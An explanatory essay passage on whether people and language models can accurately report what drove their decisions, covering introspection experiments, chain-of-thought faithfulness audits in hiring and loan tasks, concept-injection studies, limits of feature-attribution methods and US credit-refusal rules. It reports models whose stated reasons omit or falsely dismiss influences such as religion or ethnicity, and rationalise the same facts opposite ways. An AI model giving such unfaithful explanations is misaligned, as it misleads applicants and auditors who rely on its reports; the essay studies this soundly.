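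The extra information didn't necessarily come from introspection. Someone might remember previous house hunts, or already know that they would hate a small home. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person. They accept that they haven't ruled it out. A stronger test would be to change how people choose in a way they couldn't predict, and then check whether they could report the change. Researchers have since tried this kind of test on language models.

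The accuracy of people's reports ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than others. Some of this variation is measurement error, since each person's correlation was calculated from only nine attributes. Still, an employer can't identify the recruiters whose reports are accurate by asking them how introspective they are.

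### Why both findings can be right

Apart from the disagreement about introspection, the two sets of results fit together well. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate about causes that are noticeable and plausible, and the attributes of the homes were both. Participants saw them in a table a hundred times, and each was a respectable reason for choosing a home. Many participants may also have settled on a rule early, such as always taking the bigger home, and then only had to remember it.

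Few recruiters intend to give any weight to the name on a job application, and most would deny doing so. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of attributes presented less explicitly. People may also be motivated not to notice their social biases, or may not want to admit them.

A recruiter could do very well on a test that correlates reported weights with actual ones and still miss a bias completely. Suppose a recruiter puts weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on eight qualifications, and 0.15 on having a white-sounding name. The recruiter reports the first eight weights perfectly but reports zero for the name. The correlation between reported and actual weights is 0.99. The name has more weight than either of the last two qualifications, but omitting it barely lowers the correlation because the other eight weights are right.

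Small biases are also hard to notice in one's own decisions. In the experiment on 108 large firms, the average racial gap was about two percentage points. If a recruiter had a gap of that size, the few rejections that depended on the applicant's name might not have felt unusual. The recruiter could find the gap only by counting decisions, which an outsider with the same records could do equally well.

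A recruiter's explanation for rejecting an applicant is reasonable evidence about which qualifications mattered, especially if given soon after the decision. It is much weaker evidence that race or sex played no part.

### What nobody in these studies measured

This conclusion about race and sex is an inference from studies of other kinds of decisions. Morris and colleagues studied homes and films, Johansson and colleagues studied attractiveness, and the older experiments tested influences such as pills and swinging cords. Tierney and colleagues studied sex and hiring, but they used a simulation and measured average differences, not whether each evaluator could report their own bias. The field experiments with fictitious applicants measured real employers' behaviour but did not ask the recruiters for their reasons.

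Researchers could directly test how well people detect their own bias. They could ask recruiters to make a hundred choices between pairs of applicants, vary the names independently of the qualifications, and estimate how much weight each recruiter gave to the names. They could then ask the recruiters to report that weight, and ask observers to estimate it from the same choices. If the observers were more accurate, that would be strong evidence that outsiders can detect this kind of bias better than the people who have it.

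After a hundred pairs, many recruiters would guess the test's purpose and might choose more carefully than they do at work, as some men in the hiring simulation apparently did. If a recruiter denied a bias that was evident in their choices, researchers still couldn't tell whether the recruiter was unaware of it or hiding it.

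## What language models can report about their own decisions

Researchers can measure what influenced a model's decision by changing one detail of the input and rerunning the model, then compare the result with the model's self-report. Many models produce one kind of self-report, a chain of thought, without being asked. This is the reasoning text that comes before the answer, and an employer may take it for the model's reasons.

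An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a chain of thought can leave out a factor that influenced the answer, as Rastogi (2026) recounts in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Later researchers have asked how often this happens in ordinary decisions, and whether models could report the factor if asked.

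### Searching for influences that the reasoning leaves out

An auditor usually tests a trait that somebody has thought of in advance, such as race. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that proposes the traits itself. They ran it on seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had three tasks: choosing candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students to a university. The program works in four steps:

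1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests features that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's religion or tone of writing. It doesn't see any decisions by the model under test.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it. The program discards features whose two versions differ too much in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on each version separately and writes out its reasoning. The program applies McNemar's test to the discordant pairs, with a stricter threshold than usual because it tests dozens of features.
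4. A further model reads the reasoning in the discordant pairs and judges whether it cites the feature as a factor. If more than 30% of the pairs cite it, the program drops the feature.

The remaining features shift decisions but rarely appear in the stated reasons. To save money, the program also drops features before testing their effect if they already appear often in the reasoning on the original applications.

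In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where it approved one version of an application and rejected the other. In one such pair, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when rejecting the application, but as outweighed by good credit when approving it.

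The same model also assessed a loan application from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described the applicant as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was implausible for a janitor, suggested possible fraud and rejected the application. When it described the applicant as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Either explanation would look sensible to someone who had not read the other. Psychologists had already looked for this pattern in people, to see whether they change their standards to suit the candidate.

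A single discordant pair is weak evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version once, at a temperature that let chance affect the wording, so some decisions would have differed even between identical applications. The size of the religion effect and its significance level imply roughly 350 discordant pairs among the 2,500 loan applications, about 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 the majority one. Chance may account for many of these, and in those cases it was correct to leave religion out of the reasoning.

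Chance can't explain all the omissions. The net shift was about 92 decisions, but religion was mentioned in the reasoning for only about 43 pairs (12.4% of 350). Even if religion changed the decision in all 43, there were about 50 other pairs in which it changed the decision but wasn't mentioned.

### Influences that the reasoning does cite

Models cited many of the other influences openly. In the loan task, 99 features significantly shifted the decisions of a model called QwQ-32B, and its reasoning cited 96 of them too often for the program to count them as hidden. These examples come from several models:

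| Feature | Task | Shift in acceptance | How often the reasoning cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living near the job instead of abroad | Hiring | 20.0 points | 100% |
| Willingness to learn | Hiring | 18.0 | 100% |
| Good English | Hiring | 21.5 | 79% |
| Minority religion | Loans | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Female applicant | Admissions | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Formal tone | Loans | 4.4 | 2.4% |
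| Minority ethnicity | Loans | 6.0 | 1.7% |

The cited features in the table have large effects and are mostly acceptable reasons for a decision, while the uncited features have small effects and include several protected attributes. Every uncited effect of sex favoured women, and every uncited effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group, consistent with the slight tilt other audits have found in recent models.

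A feature that affects a model's decisions can appear in its reasoning on one task and be missing on another. Good English also helped loan applicants with three of the models, by 2 to 5 points, but it rarely appeared in those models' reasoning. An auditor who found that a model's reasoning disclosed such features in hiring couldn't assume the same for loans.

The program also counts a feature as cited when the reasoning mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this in the loan task, describing demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If those details did affect its decisions, the denial was false, yet the program would have grouped it with reasoning that openly admitted their influence.

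To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted 80 biases in one model through its instructions. They told the model to hide half of them and disclose the rest. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly dropped all 40 disclosed ones. It can't find an influence that no model suggests in the first step.

### Asking what the answer relied on

A model that leaves an influence out of its reasoning might still report it when asked. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models factual questions along with an answer suggested by the user. They told the models to finish with a line naming any supplied information their answers depended on.

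To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, they asked each question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model had originally rejected the suggested answer, or if it gave that answer in at least three of the repeats.

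Nine of the 11 models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited the user in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 55% and 23%. Zhou and colleagues calculate a balanced accuracy by averaging the share of influential suggestions that a model acknowledges and the share of other suggestions that it correctly leaves out. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66, and no other model did better.

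Training made the models' reports of what influenced them much more accurate. Zhou and colleagues took four smaller models' own responses, corrected the final line to match the measured influence, and trained the models on the result. Balanced accuracy for one of them, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When they instead trained a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74 but the final line stayed at 0.50, so a user who saw only the answer would have learned nothing about the suggestion's influence. Training on user suggestions alone also made the models worse at reporting the influence of other sources, such as retrieved documents.

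Another approach is to test whether a model's stated reason affects its choice. Rastogi had small models choose between short profiles, such as profiles of films, and identify what was missing from one they had rejected. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the complaint was true, Rastogi added the fact and asked again. In one of three versions of the experiment, this moved the choice towards the rejected option more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The other two showed no clear difference. Some of these failures may be less common in larger models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that each doubling in size made models about 12 percentage points better at finding an edit that changed their own prediction.

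### Preferences that a model can't guess

A model, like a person, may report its preferences correctly just by guessing what most people want. To prevent this, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models random preferences in *Self-Interpretability*. Adam Morris, a co-author, also led the study of how people choose between rental homes.

Plunkett and colleagues created 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats. Each kind of choice involved five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The character chose whichever option had the higher weighted total. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices but never showed the models the weights.

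They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character, and estimated from these the weights that the models were actually using. In separate sessions, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models couldn't look back at their choices to work out the answer. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights in use:

| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
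|---|---|---|
| By the original model, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that common sense was almost useless here. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. This training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had taught the models. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

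These correlations don't require precise information about the weights. Suppose a model could detect only whether each attribute counted for or against an option, and reported 100 or −100 accordingly. If it got every direction right and the true weights were spread evenly, the correlation would be 0.87. A correlation of 0.75 is therefore compatible with a model that has accurate information about most of the directions and little about the sizes. The direction is still useful for an audit, because it would show which group a feature favours.

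Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training the models to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes, as someone can memorise a fact about themselves. The description would then be correct without depending on the process that produces the choices.

### A model that decided well and reported badly

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with models whose internals they could inspect. They call a report faithful if it matches the weights in use, which can happen by luck or by rote, and grounded if the decision process causes it.

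They trained Qwen3-32B on characters' choices, never on reports, and saved copies as it learned:

| Training steps | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage the model chose well but could barely describe how it chose. An auditor who saw good decisions and confident reports would have had no reason to suspect this. The model later began to report accurately, without any training aimed at it. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but never learned to report the weights. Two of them ended with reports that tended to be the opposite of the truth, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

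The reports in the table came from a model that had to answer without reasoning first. In a single run with reasoning turned on, the early reports were much better, so some of the gap may reflect how the researchers asked.

To find out what had changed between the two stages, Atkinson and colleagues used ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of a model's internal computation and observing the effect. They switched off what the model had learned in successive layers and found that the preferences were located five or six layers earlier in the later copy. They suspect that the parts of the model that put things into words can use the preferences only if they appear early enough. A second experiment supports this. Qwen3-14B reported badly when training could change all 40 of its layers, but much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20.

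### Testing for a shared cause

If a model's report about a decision is grounded, the parts of the network that produce the decision should also help produce the report. Atkinson and colleagues built a test for this that doesn't involve reading the report.

They taught both copies of the model the preferences of one new character, storing what each learned in a small set of extra weights. They then estimated how much each part of those extra weights contributed to the output, once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting. This gave two lists of scores, *a* for choosing and *b* for reporting, which they compared using the cosine similarity:

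similarity = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

The similarity is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and about 0 if the two lists are unrelated. Across 32 characters, it averaged 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.16 to 0.36.

Atkinson and colleagues also checked this by keeping only the extra weights that mattered most for one task, switching off the rest, and testing the model on the other task. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer of these weights to recover the same share of the original effect.

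This is good evidence that the two groups of models work differently, but we can't yet tell from the test whether to believe a particular model. The accurate reporters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a model one standard deviation below their average would score 0.08, the same as a typical inaccurate reporter. In the main comparison, all the accurate reporters came from the later copy and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier copy, so the similarity might partly reflect some other difference between the copies. The preferences were also simple weighted sums of five attributes, which are far easier to trace than whatever a model does with a real résumé.

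### Injecting a concept

Plunkett and colleagues changed a model's preferences through training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed its activations directly while it was running, then asked whether it noticed. Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection:

1. The model's description of its internal state is accurate.
2. The description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
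3. This influence is internal. A model that works out its state by rereading its own output doesn't qualify.
4. The model registers a fact about its state before describing it, and doesn't simply turn the state into words.

The last is the hardest to establish. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because that word has become likely. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The injected concept isn't itself an answer to that question, so the model needs a further step to answer yes.

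To find the activation pattern that represents a word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a request to talk about that word and subtracted its average activations on similar requests about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts, and added the pattern for one word to its activations in some trials but not others. In about 20% of trials with an injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected an injected thought before it had mentioned the word, and named the word correctly. None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often, so the injections weren't simply making it more likely to say yes to any question.

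Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that the injections are unlike anything in ordinary use. After naming the concept, the models also often embellished their reports with descriptions of how it felt, which the experiment could not verify.

### A prompt that looks like an injection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such results fall short of introspection in a stronger sense. They set two conditions. The report must rest on privileged access, meaning the model couldn't have worked it out from the input alone. It must also come from a second process that represents the first. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activation values exceeded some limit would detect injections reliably, but nobody would say it was monitoring its own thoughts.

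Lindsey's injections meet the first condition, since nothing in the text reveals them. But every altered trial in that experiment was also unusual, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would give the same answers. Singh and colleagues added trials that were unusual for a different reason. They left the activations unchanged and included an instruction in the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

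Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, so they used models that anyone can download. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the original pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But both also frequently reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. When they offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

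Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model predicts labels that researchers derived from its own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted the labels as well as the model did. The model could therefore have succeeded without access to its internal states.

They conclude that there is too little evidence that models have the ability, not that models lack it. The prompt test supports that modest conclusion. A model could detect a real change in its own state without being able to identify its cause, much as someone can notice feeling anxious without knowing why.

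### Later experiments on altered activations

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that noticing an anomaly can itself be introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it. They injected a concept into three models' activations at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked each model which position it was, or whether there had been no injection. Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The models' average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%, though only on concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. The models gave few correct answers when the researchers put the concept's word into the text instead.

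Zou and colleagues also traced how the models produced these reports. One small group of components affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two others helped determine which position it reported. When the researchers redirected the latter to a different position, the models most often named that position instead. This is causal evidence about where the reports come from, but it doesn't show whether the process represents the model's own state in the sense that Singh and colleagues require.

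Other models failed a similar test. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the computation of eight downloadable models and asked them whether anything had changed. The probability that an altered run would get a higher "something changed" score than an unaltered one was 0.5007, practically the same as guessing. Yet a simple classifier that read the activations identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, so the information was present in those two models. A model trained specifically to report such changes did so almost perfectly.

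Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of settings. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside the model OLMo 3 32B. The finished model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made it a few layers later. A researcher who tried only the later layer would have rated the model's ability much lower.

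Rubin and colleagues also give a reason to interpret the successes cautiously. A simple classifier could locate the altered sentence with 37.2% accuracy even in an untrained network, compared with about 11% for guessing, so an alteration this large leaves a trace that is easy to detect. A model that can report such an alteration may still be unable to report the ordinary computation behind a loan decision, which leaves no such obvious trace.

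### Where the tests of people and models match

Plunkett and colleagues point out that their trained models reached correlations close to the best human result, the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for rental homes. But the human participants had no training in reporting, so the models' scores before training, about 0.5, are the fairer comparison. Morris and colleagues also computed a correlation for each person across nine attributes, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled 500 weights from 100 characters. In addition, the models chose for fictional characters, using preferences that researchers had given them, while people used their own. Because of these differences, comparing the two numbers can't establish whether people or models report better.

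Tests with observers allow a closer comparison between people and models. Morris and colleagues found that people described their own choices better than observers who had seen all of those choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first one's behaviour from examples, and that the first did better. The book's verdict on privileged access in models is "mixed", because a study of grammatical judgements found no such advantage. Even where a model has an advantage, it may come from working out its answer internally and then reporting it. That would let the model predict its decision but not explain it, whereas the people in the homes study had to report their reasons.

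Lindsey also ran a test that resembles choice blindness experiments, in which people defended choosing a photograph they had rejected. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 typically called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the model's activations just before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text.

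This doesn't show that models are better than people at spotting a switched choice, because the word "bread" made no sense in the reply, while the swapped photographs showed a face that the person might well have chosen. For a fair comparison, researchers could reverse a model's decision on a borderline application and ask it to explain the reversed decision as its own.

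## Explaining one output by scoring its inputs

An auditor who doesn't trust a model's report of its own reasons can try to calculate which inputs mattered. Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. The auditor supplies the model, the case to explain and a baseline to compare it with. Inputs that raised the output relative to the baseline get positive scores, and inputs that lowered it get negative ones.

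The choice of baseline matters even for a very simple model. Under the earlier hiring formula, an applicant with five years' experience, a test mark of 42 and a long career break scored 20 + 42 − 6 = 56 points. Those three contributions use a baseline of zero for every input. If applicants average six years' experience and a mark of 40, and one in four has had a long career break, the average score is 62.5. Compared with that average, the applicant's inputs contribute −4, 2 and −4.5, which add up to the shortfall of 6.5 points. Both lists are correct, even though experience contributes positively in the first and negatively in the second.

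### Shapley values

In that formula every input adds its own points, so subtraction is enough. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, a career break might count against only applicants with little experience, and then it isn't obvious how to divide the lost points between the break and the lack of experience.

Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 for a different problem, dividing the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. For a model with *d* inputs, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give a formula equivalent to this one for the score of input *i*:

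φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others vary.

The formula describes revealing the applicant's inputs one at a time and measuring how much the average output changes when input *i* is revealed. The score for *i* is the average of these changes over every possible order. The scores for all the inputs always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output. With 20 inputs, each score requires considering about half a million sets, so software usually works from a sample.

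### A postcode that always matches the group

The scoring formula doesn't specify how the other inputs should vary, and that choice can determine whether a protected attribute gets a score at all. Suppose a model's output is 10 times a postcode indicator, which is either 0 or 1. The data also include each person's group, which the model doesn't use. The group, also coded 0 or 1, always matches the postcode, and each value occurs half the time. For a person whose value is 1, the output is 10 and the average output is 5, so the scores for postcode and group must add up to 5.

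| What is known about the person | Average output, inputs varied independently | Average output, inputs varied as they occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Postcode only | 10 | 10 |
| Group only | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If the inputs vary independently, revealing the postcode adds 5 points in either order and revealing the group adds nothing, so postcode gets 5 and group gets 0. If they vary together, as they do in the data, whichever is revealed first adds 5 points, because revealing it also reveals the other, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 2.5.

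Both results are calculated correctly. The first shows which inputs the formula uses, and the second shows how much each input helps someone predict the output. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, credits Hugh Chen and colleagues with showing in 2020 that the two approaches give different scores for the same model and case.

Either answer can mislead an auditor. One who sees a score of 0 for group might conclude that the model treats the groups alike, although it gives everyone in one group 10 and everyone in the other 0. One who sees 2.5 might wrongly accuse the developers of using group membership directly.

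Developers often leave the protected attribute out of the model. Postcode then gets all 5 points under both approaches, and the scores don't show that it is a proxy. To find that out, the auditor has to do a bias audit, using data on which group people belong to and comparing outcomes between groups.

Another option is to score related inputs together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that when the inputs include one group of correlated features, scoring each feature separately fails even on very simple functions, but scoring whole groups can work. In the example, postcode and group together get 5 points however the inputs vary. Someone still has to decide which inputs belong together, and may overlook those that act as proxies.

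### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the closest copies. The formula's coefficients are the scores. Like SHAP, it needs only black-box access.

Integrated gradients requires access to the model's internals, because it uses the slope of the output with respect to each input. It starts from a baseline *b*, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual case *x*. The score of input *i* is its total change multiplied by the average slope along the way:

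*A*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

These scores add up to the difference between the output for the case and the output for the baseline.

The three methods can disagree about a model with a single input. Suppose a lender's model adds one point for each $1,000 of income up to $50,000 and nothing after that, and the average applicant gets 40 points. For an applicant who earns $60,000:

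- LIME gives income a score of 0 if the altered copies all earn more than $50,000, because small changes in income make no difference.
- SHAP gives it 10, because the applicant has 10 more points than average.
- Integrated gradients gives it 50, if the baseline is an income of zero.

Each number correctly measures something. An applicant who wants to know whether a pay rise would help needs the first number, and the third would badly mislead them.

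### What the scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score from SHAP, integrated gradients or a similar method does not, in general, mean that more of the input would raise the output. People commonly read the scores that way.

The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. Linear here means that if the model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have had alone.

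Three models that use only income show why this is a problem. Suppose the applicant earns $60,000. Half the people in the baseline also earn $60,000, and the other half earn $30,000.

| Model | Output at $60,000 | Effect of $1,000 more, near $60,000 | Output at $30,000 | Average output | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | +1 | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| B | 50 | −1 | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| C | 50 | +1 | 70 | 60 | −10 |

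Models A and B give income the same score, but a pay rise helps the applicant under A and hurts them under B. Models A and C treat incomes near the applicant's identically, but their income scores have opposite signs because the models differ in how they treat people who earn half as much.

Suppose an auditor guesses from the score whether a pay rise would help. A and B have the same score, so the auditor must treat them alike. If the auditor says "help" with probability *t*, the guess is right with probability *t* for A and 1 − *t* for B. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would with a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two ways the output might respond near the case, there are two models, one responding each way, that get the same score. So no rule based on the score can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

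The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes some values further away. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

The flexibility that drives the theorem also means that a firm can make a biased model's scores look innocent.

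A guarantee has to hold for every possible model, so the scores might still be reliable for real ones. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit applications) and three of images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on the tables, but no better than chance on images.

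The result matters in practice, but it concerns only one use of SHAP scores. They can't be relied on to show how the model's output would change if an applicant's inputs changed. They can still correctly divide, among the inputs, the difference between the model's output for that applicant and its average output.

All these methods still recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. For extremely small changes, the slope at the applicant's own values is reliable, while SHAP and integrated gradients may not be. Anyone can also find out how the model responds to a change by making the change and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting sensitivity.

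### Disagreement between methods and between models

Bordt and colleagues contrast feature attribution with the theory of computation, where mathematicians proposed several definitions of what a machine can compute and then proved them equivalent. Attribution methods are all meant to show which inputs are important, but they give very different explanations of the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues accept that some other kinds of explanation have a clear meaning, such as counterfactual explanations, which describe what change would have altered the output.

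The same method can also give different scores depending on how the output is measured. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions and scored the words of the prompt by their contribution to three quantities: the model's raw score for each word it chose, the probability of that word, and the logarithm of that probability. The rankings based on probability and log-probability had an average correlation of only 0.47, even though a word with a higher probability always has a higher log-probability. The other two comparisons gave 0.57 and 0.62.

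Retraining a model can also change how SHAP ranks its inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report that this could happen in 68% of 77 public datasets when the same kind of model was trained again from a different random starting point. It happens because some inputs are correlated. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, one training run may rely mostly on the first and another on the second, with almost equal accuracy.

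Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can then follow each model, stay the same between models, and always place one of the two inputs above the other. A ranking that follows each model will change between models, so a fixed ranking will be wrong about at least one of them. Calling the two inputs tied avoids this problem but leaves them unranked. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties.

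They also describe a lender whose stated reason for refusing credit changes from income to debt ratio depending on the random start. The example is plausible, but their survey measured each input's importance averaged over many cases, so the 68% is not the share of individual refusals whose explanation would change. Averaging across 25 models also has a drawback for someone refused credit, because the result describes all 25 when only one made the decision.

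The instability is a serious problem when searching for proxies. If two correlated inputs are interchangeable and only one looks suspicious, the training run can determine whether the audit finds a high score for that one.

### Scoring the words in a prompt

Scoring inputs is harder when a language model screens applicants, because the model's own text is both an output and an input. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written.

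Nguyen illustrates this with a model translating "The dog is black" into French. The words the model has already written, "Le chien est", help predict "noir", but the meaning comes from "black". An auditor can ask what predicted the next word or which part of the prompt mattered, and the scores differ between the two questions. In the test with 120 questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total score and the question 25%. Most of the rest went to markers that format the conversation. When Nguyen held the model's earlier words fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

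A hiring model might write a paragraph of reasoning and then the word "reject". Scores for that last word may fall mostly on the reasoning and make the application look unimportant, even though the reasoning came from the application. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace influence back through the generated text to the input. For example, "reject" might get 80% of its influence from a sentence about thin recent experience and 20% directly from the applicant's test mark. If that sentence gets 90% of its own influence from a career break listed in the application and 10% from the test mark, the career break accounts for 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the decision, and the test mark for the other 28%. A method that counts only direct influence from the application would assign some to the test mark but none to the career break.

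In tests on small Llama and Qwen models, this improved the scores' measured faithfulness by 40% on average. But the method sets negative influences to zero to keep the calculation stable, so the result won't show any part of the application that counted against rejection.

Researchers have not settled how to measure whether such scores are faithful. One common test hides words at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its score, and checks whether the output is preserved. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this test favors methods that give high scores. A method whose scores average 0.8 keeps about 80% of the words, which gives it an advantage over one that averages 0.2 and keeps about 20%, even if it ranks the words no better. They rescaled the scores so that every method kept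 the same share of words. No method was then best in every case at identifying words sufficient to preserve the output.

The scores contain some information. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, the ranking did better than random orderings for 91% of the words it was meant to explain. But beating random orderings is a low bar, and a name that shifts a decision only in close cases could easily rank far down the list.

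### The reasons US lenders must give

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying that someone "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is insufficient, according to the regulation as quoted by BankersOnline.

According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of this requirement, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every principal reason. More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear, but it needn't explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give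 "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons given must relate to the factors the officer reviewed. An honest officer can give such reasons and still be wrong about which factor was decisive.

For scoring systems, the CFPB accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 60:

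| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 33 | 3 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 20 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 8 | 10 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 65 | 15 | 61 | 11 |

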